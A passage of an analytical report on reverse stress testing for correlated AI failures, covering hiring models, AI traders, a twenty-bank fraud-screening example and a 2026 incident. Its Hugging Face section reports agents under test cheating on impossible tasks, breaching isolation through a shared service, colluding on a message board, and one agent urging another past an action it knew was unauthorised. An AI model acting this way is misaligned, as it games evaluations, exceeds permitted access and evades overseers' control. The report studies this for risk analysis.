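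Some of the applicants in the 20% may have been unsuitable, so the figure does not measure harm. Twenty employers who all ranked the applicants perfectly would reject the same 75%. Only the agreement that comes from shared mistakes is a failure, and measuring it requires checking the models' ratings against a reliable judgement of each applicant. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs of résumés and jobs by hand, though such ratings are subjective.

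Before 2025, several papers had warned that employers using the same algorithm could all reject the same people. In a fault tree, "rejected everywhere" is an AND gate with one branch for each employer. Analysts would have to ask whether the branches are independent, and the earlier papers gave them good reason to doubt it. The failure is an overlooked combination, since each employer knows its own model but not how similarly the others rank people.

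Someone other than the employers could measure the overlap by giving the same résumés to several models. This need not be expensive, since Chen's main tests of 67 models cost about $111.

### A crash that experiments only partly support

In this failure, AI traders all sell at once and the price collapses. A backward search reaches this scenario immediately because people already know of sudden crashes in markets with automated trading. The review *Agentic Trading* (2026) calls such crashes "mechanistically plausible" if AI traders develop similar strategies and all try to sell together.

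In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), however, prices in markets of AI traders usually settled near the asset's true value, and bubbles were weaker than in markets of people. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market with AI traders, random traders and a market maker. As AI traders replaced the random ones, the price followed the asset's true value more closely.

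These AI traders all behaved alike, but they bought when the price was too low, which reduced the original fall. Their buying makes k negative in the feedback formula, y = s/(1 − k). If k is −0.5, a shock that would otherwise lower the price by 3% lowers it by only 2%.

The same behaviour can be harmful if the traders are all wrong about the asset's value. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together. More capable models also acted more alike. The danger therefore depends on both similar traders and a shared false belief. A search that included only the traders would miss it, so analysts should also examine what all the traders read.

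*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also addresses a question much like that of a reverse stress test. It puts AI agents' measured decisions into a simulated market and finds how many agents it takes for their similarity to cause a crash. If the simulated market is realistic, a number like this is more useful than a plausible story.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700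 of them joined the attack.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents looked for a way to cheat and within hours could produce the answers, but they wrongly assumed the automated scorer would check how they had got them. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

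This is only partly an interaction failure, because a single agent that cheats is already misbehaving. But METR found that the group achieved things no agent could have done alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. OpenAI also found that agents adopted goals from one another. When one agent paused over an action it had recognised as unauthorised, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

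A suitable cut-off is 7 July, when OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after an outage. Someone could then have stated the failure as "agents under test get onto the internet and attack another company". By that date, people had documented a good deal:

| Date | What people knew |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Hammond and colleagues had described attacks by swarms of agents, hidden communication between agents, and groups with abilities that no member has alone |
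| Late May 2026 | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert traced it to agents that were using an internal service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the outage, responders found that someone had seriously compromised the service, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board |

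The rows for May to July come from OpenAI's technical report.

Before May, the obstacle to a backward search was a component missing from the analyst's model. OpenAI's setup was based on the assumption that the agents were isolated, so a list of their communication channels would have been empty. But the agents all installed software through the same internal service, which they turned into a message board and also used to reach the internet. In a fault tree, keeping agents off the internet and keeping them apart would look like two separate safeguards, but both depended on this service. An analyst who listed every place where the agents could write and read would have had a good chance of noticing the service, even without knowing of any flaw in it.

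By 7 July, some people knew about the message board, but not everyone who needed to know had been told. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. If a premortem had included the team from May and the responders from June, the participants could probably have connected the message board with the risk of an attack.

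That premortem would have been less likely to predict how the agents would react to one another. OpenAI called the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which persistent agents had impossible tasks and received messages that drew them away from their own goals. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of advanced AI agents forming a collective that posed an obvious risk. Even one of the attack's investigators describes being surprised by it in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

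A backward search on 7 July would therefore probably have found that agents could break out and share what they learned, but probably not that 700 of them would join one attack. OpenAI did not need to predict the number, because cutting off the shared service would have removed the agents' main route to one another and to the internet.

Some details are uncertain. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and their data left out a small part of the agents' communication. They also relied heavily on AI agents, which they said were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. However, their account of the main events broadly matches OpenAI's.

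OpenAI later found that running its agents with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack computer systems in this test by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but a reverse stress test of the public product could therefore have missed a danger in the company's own laboratory.

### How hindsight makes the search look easier

Anyone who knows about the attack on Hugging Face can pick out the relevant passages in the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues. But the report lists more than 30 kinds of problem, which form more than 400 pairs, and a reader at the time had no way to know which would matter first. As with the gilt crisis, hindsight also tells us which failure to start the backward search from. In June 2026, "agents under test leak a model" would have seemed as reasonable a starting point as the attack on Hugging Face.

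Hindsight also makes warnings easier to see. OpenAI improved its methods for detecting this kind of behaviour once it knew from the incident what to look for, so some signs now visible in its records would have been much harder to spot at the time.

The blind test suggested earlier for a bank's near misses would be fairer. Most people who work on AI security probably know about this attack, so the test could instead use a language model whose training data ended before July 2026, as long as reviewers also counted its false alarms.

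## A worked search in a sector that relies on AI agents

In an invented example, each of twenty banks handles a million payments a day and uses an AI agent to screen them for fraud. The agent lets most payments through and flags the rest, which wait until a person reviews them. When each agent relies only on its own bank's payments, it flags 0.5% of them, or 5,000 a day. Each bank has enough staff to review 2%, or 20,000 a day, so it seems to have plenty of spare capacity.

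These agents have little power, because a person decides what happens to every flagged payment. Most real agents in finance are similarly limited. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that gave full answers to a Bank of England and FCA survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

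### From a growing queue to a reaction

The failure outcome is that, in most of the twenty banks, flagged payments arrive faster than staff can review them. This wording mentions neither AI nor fraud, so it leaves the cause open.

Working backward, the analysts reason that either the staff review less than usual or the agents flag more. For the agents to be the cause, their flag rate has to quadruple, which a huge wave of fraud or a bad model update could bring about. Before settling for one of these, the analysts ask what else an agent looks at besides the payment itself.

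The answer here is a shared fraud database that the banks built years ago so that their investigators could warn one another. The banks gave their agents access when they installed them, and each agent now posts its flags there and reads everyone else's. For every percentage point of payments that the other banks flag on average, an agent flags an extra 0.8 percentage points of its own bank's payments, so the reaction strength, r, is 0.8.

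### Why one bank sees no danger

A bank that holds the other nineteen fixed at 0.5% calculates its own flag rate as

0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9%

That is less than half of what its staff can review. Even a live trial would confirm the figure if this bank was the first to connect its agent to the database.

But once every agent reads the database, each bank's flags raise everyone else's. By the feedback formula from the bond example, with r in place of k, the rate settles at

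0.5/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5%

Each bank now gets 25,000 flags a day and its queue grows by 5,000 a day. After four days, a newly flagged payment waits a full day for review. This happens without a wave of fraud, a faulty update or any other outside shock.

The danger also grows slowly at first as banks connect their agents:

| Banks whose agents read the database | Flag rate at those banks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% |
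| 5 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.1% |
| 15 | 1.5% |
| 18 | 1.9% |
| 19 | 2.2% |
| 20 | 2.5% |

When half the banks have connected, the rate is barely higher than in the first bank's trial. The last two banks to join cause the failure, although they do exactly what the others did.

If all twenty connected at once and their agents reread the database every hour, the rate would pass 2% after seven hours. A manager who looks at a daily report would see the problem only after it had happened.

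Each agent may be working as its designers intended, since a flag at another bank is often a good reason to be suspicious. But an agent can't tell whether that flag is a new warning or a response to its own earlier one.

### An inventory of channels

The search finds this failure only if someone has recorded that the agents read one another's flags. These banks' records list the database as a data source but don't list the agents as contributors, because the records date from when investigators still posted the flags by hand.

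Analysts can find such links by listing what each agent reads and what it writes, then matching the lists across banks. There are four kinds of channel to look for:

| Channel | What to ask each bank | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which databases does the agent read, and who adds to them? | All twenty agents read the fraud database and add to it |
| Models | Whose model is it, and who decides when to update it? | All twenty banks rent one model, which its provider updates overnight |
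| Tools | Which outside services does the agent use, and what does it do if one fails? | All use the same identity-checking service and flag a payment if it gives no answer |
| Messages | Where can the agent leave text that another bank's agent might read? | In notes attached to payments |

Real banks might struggle to fill in the row on models. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reports that about half the firms in a 2024 survey only partly understood the AI they used. The Bank and the FCA also run an AI Consortium of experts from finance, technology companies and universities. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members noted that firms may have little control over changes vendors make to their products, often at short notice.

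The example exaggerates by having all twenty banks rent one model, but real firms do share providers. In the 2026 survey, the three largest providers of models accounted for 54% of the relationships that firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Consortium members thought that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies could make agents fail together even when their models differ. In the example, the loop through the database would work just as well with twenty different models, provided each reacted to the others' flags.

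### Dropping the assumptions of independence

Each row of the inventory corresponds to an assumption that a bank probably makes without writing it down, such as that its rivals' models won't all go wrong on the same night. The analysts drop these assumptions one at a time and calculate how strong the reaction would then have to be to cause failure.

Let b be the percentage of payments that agents flag before they react to one another, and c the percentage that staff can review. The banks fail when b/(1 − r) is more than c, which means when

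r > 1 − b/c

With b at 0.5 and c at 2, the limit is 0.75. The other rows of the table each drop one more assumption:

| Assumption dropped | What happens | r needed for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents ignore one another's flags | The loop through the database begins | 0.75 |
| Models go wrong separately | An update raises b to 0.8% at every bank | 0.60 |
| Tools fail separately | The identity service gives no answer for 1% of payments, which raises b to 1.5% | 0.25 |
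| Each bank has its own spare reviewers | Banks share an agency that can't supply them all, so c falls to 1.5% at most of them | 0.67 |

If the agents ignored one another (r at zero), a bank would pass separate tests of the update, the faulty identity service and the shortage of reviewers. If all three happened together, the agents would flag 1.8%, and banks that could review only 1.5% would fail even with r at zero.

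The failure outcome is a queue that staff can't clear, so the search should include anything that affects the reviewers, who are easy to forget because they aren't part of the AI system. The inventory of agents' channels would miss the staffing agency, so the analysts would also need to look at the banks' contracts for temporary staff.

### Measuring the reaction

The analysts now need to find out whether r is above or below 0.75. A bank can measure its own agent's reaction by replaying a day's payments through a test copy, once with no flags from other banks and once with flags on 0.5% of those banks' payments. If the agent flags 0.5% the first time and 0.9% the second, the 0.4-point increase is 0.8 times the 0.5% that the bank put in.

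The replay needs many payments. With 10,000, the bank would expect only about 40 extra flags, and chance alone could put its estimate of r between about 0.55 and 1.05. With a million, the range narrows to about 0.78 to 0.83, which is enough to show that r is above the limit.

One level of flags isn't enough, however, because an agent may react differently when the others flag a lot. The bank should repeat the replay at several levels up to the point of failure:

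| Flag rate the bank feeds in | Flag rate of its own agent |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 1.3% |
| 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 2.1% |

If every bank's agent behaves like this, the rate keeps rising as long as the agent's own rate is higher than the rate at other banks that it is responding to. Here it is higher all the way to 2%, so the rise continues until staff are overwhelmed. If the designers had made the agent ignore any flags beyond the first 1%, its own rate could never have gone above 1.3%. But an agent that reacts only when other banks flag more than 1% would look harmless in a replay at 0.5%.

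The invented flags also have to be realistic. An agent may react little to flags scattered at random but strongly to flags on payments that resemble the ones it is handling. The bank could get more realistic flags by running twenty copies of its agent on different payments and letting them read one another's output. This would show the loop directly, without the bank having to estimate r first. The bank would have to repeat the test after each model update, since an update can change r.

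### What a bank can do alone

A single bank can improve on its 0.9% result even though it can't see the other agents. It can calculate what would happen if they all behaved like its own. The calculation is one line, 0.5/(1 − 0.8), and it gives the right answer in this example because the agents are alike.

It can also understate the risk. Suppose one bank's agent reacts with a strength of only 0.65, while the average across all twenty is 0.8. If the bank assumes that the other agents react like its own, it calculates a flag rate of 0.5/(1 − 0.65), or about 1.4%. Its real flag rate would be about 2.1%, because most of the flags its agent reads come from agents that react more strongly.

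To do better, the bank needs information that others hold:

| What the search needs | Who has it |
|---|---|
| How many flags staff can review | Each bank, and the agency that supplies extra staff |
| Which agents read and write to the database | The database's operator |
| Which banks use the same model, and when it will change | The model's provider |
| Which banks rely on the same identity service | The service's operator |
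| How strongly each agent reacts | Each bank, once it has run the replay |
| The average reaction across the sector | Nobody, until someone collects the banks' results |

An authority is the natural body to collect this data, since banks may not want to tell rivals how their fraud checks work. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record a similar view among members, who thought that some errors could spread slowly between firms and become visible only when someone compared the firms, and that regulators would have to help make such comparisons possible. In the example, a rise to 1.2% at one bank could be an ordinary bad day, but the same rise at all twenty on the same morning would be a clear warning.

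### Breaking the loop

One bank can protect itself by disconnecting its agent from the database. Its flag rate falls back to 0.5%, but it loses the other banks' warnings, and real fraudsters may get through. The other nineteen banks settle at about 2.2%, so they still fail, and the first bank's customers still wait for payments that those banks are holding.

The banks would need 25% more reviewers to keep up with a flag rate of 2.5%. If the next model update raised r to 0.85, the rate would settle at 3.3%, and even the larger staff would be overwhelmed.

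Changing what the agents share would be cheaper. If each agent marked the flags that rested on its own bank's payments, and the others ignored the rest, no flag could echo. The rate would settle at 0.9%, the same rate the single bank calculated. Alternatively, the banks could share a warning only after a reviewer had confirmed the fraud. That would break the loop almost completely, because flagging more honest payments doesn't create more confirmed frauds. However, warnings would arrive later, perhaps after a fraudster had moved on to the next bank. Marking the flags therefore seems the better choice, though it only works if nearly all the banks do it.

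The banks also need a way to stop the loop if it starts anyway. Some Consortium members worried in February that a kill switch for a faulty system might also block payments across the financial system. In the example, turning off the agents would force each bank either to let payments through unscreened or to hold them all. A switch that cuts off only the database would bring the rate back to 0.5% and keep the screening going, but the banks would be unlikely to build one unless they knew about the loop.

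### What authorities have proposed

UK authorities have recognised this type of danger for some time. In its April 2025 report, the Bank of England warned that firms can each manage their own risks well and still cause trouble together, because they may lack the information or the incentive to consider the whole system. Its Financial Policy Committee suggested it might later use system-wide exercises and reports of AI incidents to learn more. It also noted that the effects of AI may not show up quickly in the data it usually watches, such as market prices. The banks' flag rates, for example, would not show up quickly in that data.

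The Treasury Committee called for faster action in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January. The committee noted that neither the Bank nor the FCA ran cyber or market stress tests specific to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the committee wanted both regulators to start running these tests so that firms could prepare for market shocks caused by automated systems.

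Such a test would be useful, but if it starts from a market shock, it is a forward test and could easily miss the twenty banks' failure, which involves no shock and no market. To find that failure, the authorities would have to start from an outcome such as "people cannot make payments for two days" and accept that they might find nothing had gone wrong beforehand.

The Bank replied on 1 April in Breeden's (2026) *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, which rejected the MPs' description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". *Regulators reject Treasury Committee's claims on wait and see approach to AI* (Financial Institutions News, 2026) reports that the Treasury and the FCA rejected it too. Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank was studying scenarios for how AI might affect the economy and markets, adding AI to its cyber and operational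 tests, and working with other countries on simulations of AI traders, but she did not promise a separate AI stress test. The MPs' chair, Meg Hillier, gave the Bank only partial credit in a response quoted by Insurance Journal.

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) shows that the Committee had asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on AI agents in payments as well as in financial markets. Payments deserve attention because a loop like the one in the example can harm customers without moving any market price.

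### What they have begun

The most advanced official work is on trading. In Project Logos, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements put AI agents into a simulated market. Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that the project aims to learn which design features make the agents herd, meaning they all buy or sell together. She said the work could also explore whether markets need an emergency stop for faulty AI, or agents whose goals take the public interest into account.

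This is close to measuring r for traders, and the same method would suit payments. Testing the agents that banks actually use would be more convincing, because a small difference in how strongly agents react can decide whether the sector fails.

Breeden also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything that agents do. The invented banks, where a person checks every flagged payment, show one reason. This safeguard fails because the number of flags can grow within hours, too quickly for the banks to add reviewers.

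Consortium members preferred war games to forecasts of particular outcomes, and suggested using them where human review isn't practical. In a war game about payments, several teams could each play one bank's agent and staff, responding to one another as the queues grow. It might reveal reactions that the formula leaves out, such as customers who see a delay and send the payment again.

The international Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, has concentrated on what each institution should do. In a report of 10 June 2026, it called on financial institutions to create safeguards against AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). Its 12 practices for responsible adoption cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident handling, as Business Quarter's *Bank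 warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports. A bank could follow all of them conscientiously and still arrive at 0.9%, unless its tests included the other banks' reactions.

In October, Jessica Rusu of the FCA told firms to stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure. The FCA also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, Legal 500 reports. Near misses could provide early evidence of a loop. When eighteen of the invented banks had connected their agents, their flag rates had already risen from 0.5% to 1.9% and their staff were almost fully occupied. But every payment was still reviewed on time, so a bank might not think it had anything to report. The FCA could avoid this by asking firms to report large unexplained changes in an agent's behaviour, even if no customer has suffered.

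By November 2026, the Financial Policy Committee was warning that AI agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent did what its owner intended. According to Business Quarter, the committee still considered agents' use in the most important financial functions to be limited, and wanted safeguards to grow along with the agents' authority. In the twenty-bank example, the agents' authority never changes and the danger comes entirely from how many of them read the same database, so that number may also be worth watching.

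The authorities could collect much of the missing information with the survey they already run. They could ask each firm which outside sources its agents both read and write to, and how much the agents' decisions change when the firm removes those sources in a test. The answers would give them a partial inventory and a rough value for r. But the survey comes out only every two years, and the invented sector went from safe to failing when two more banks connected their agents.
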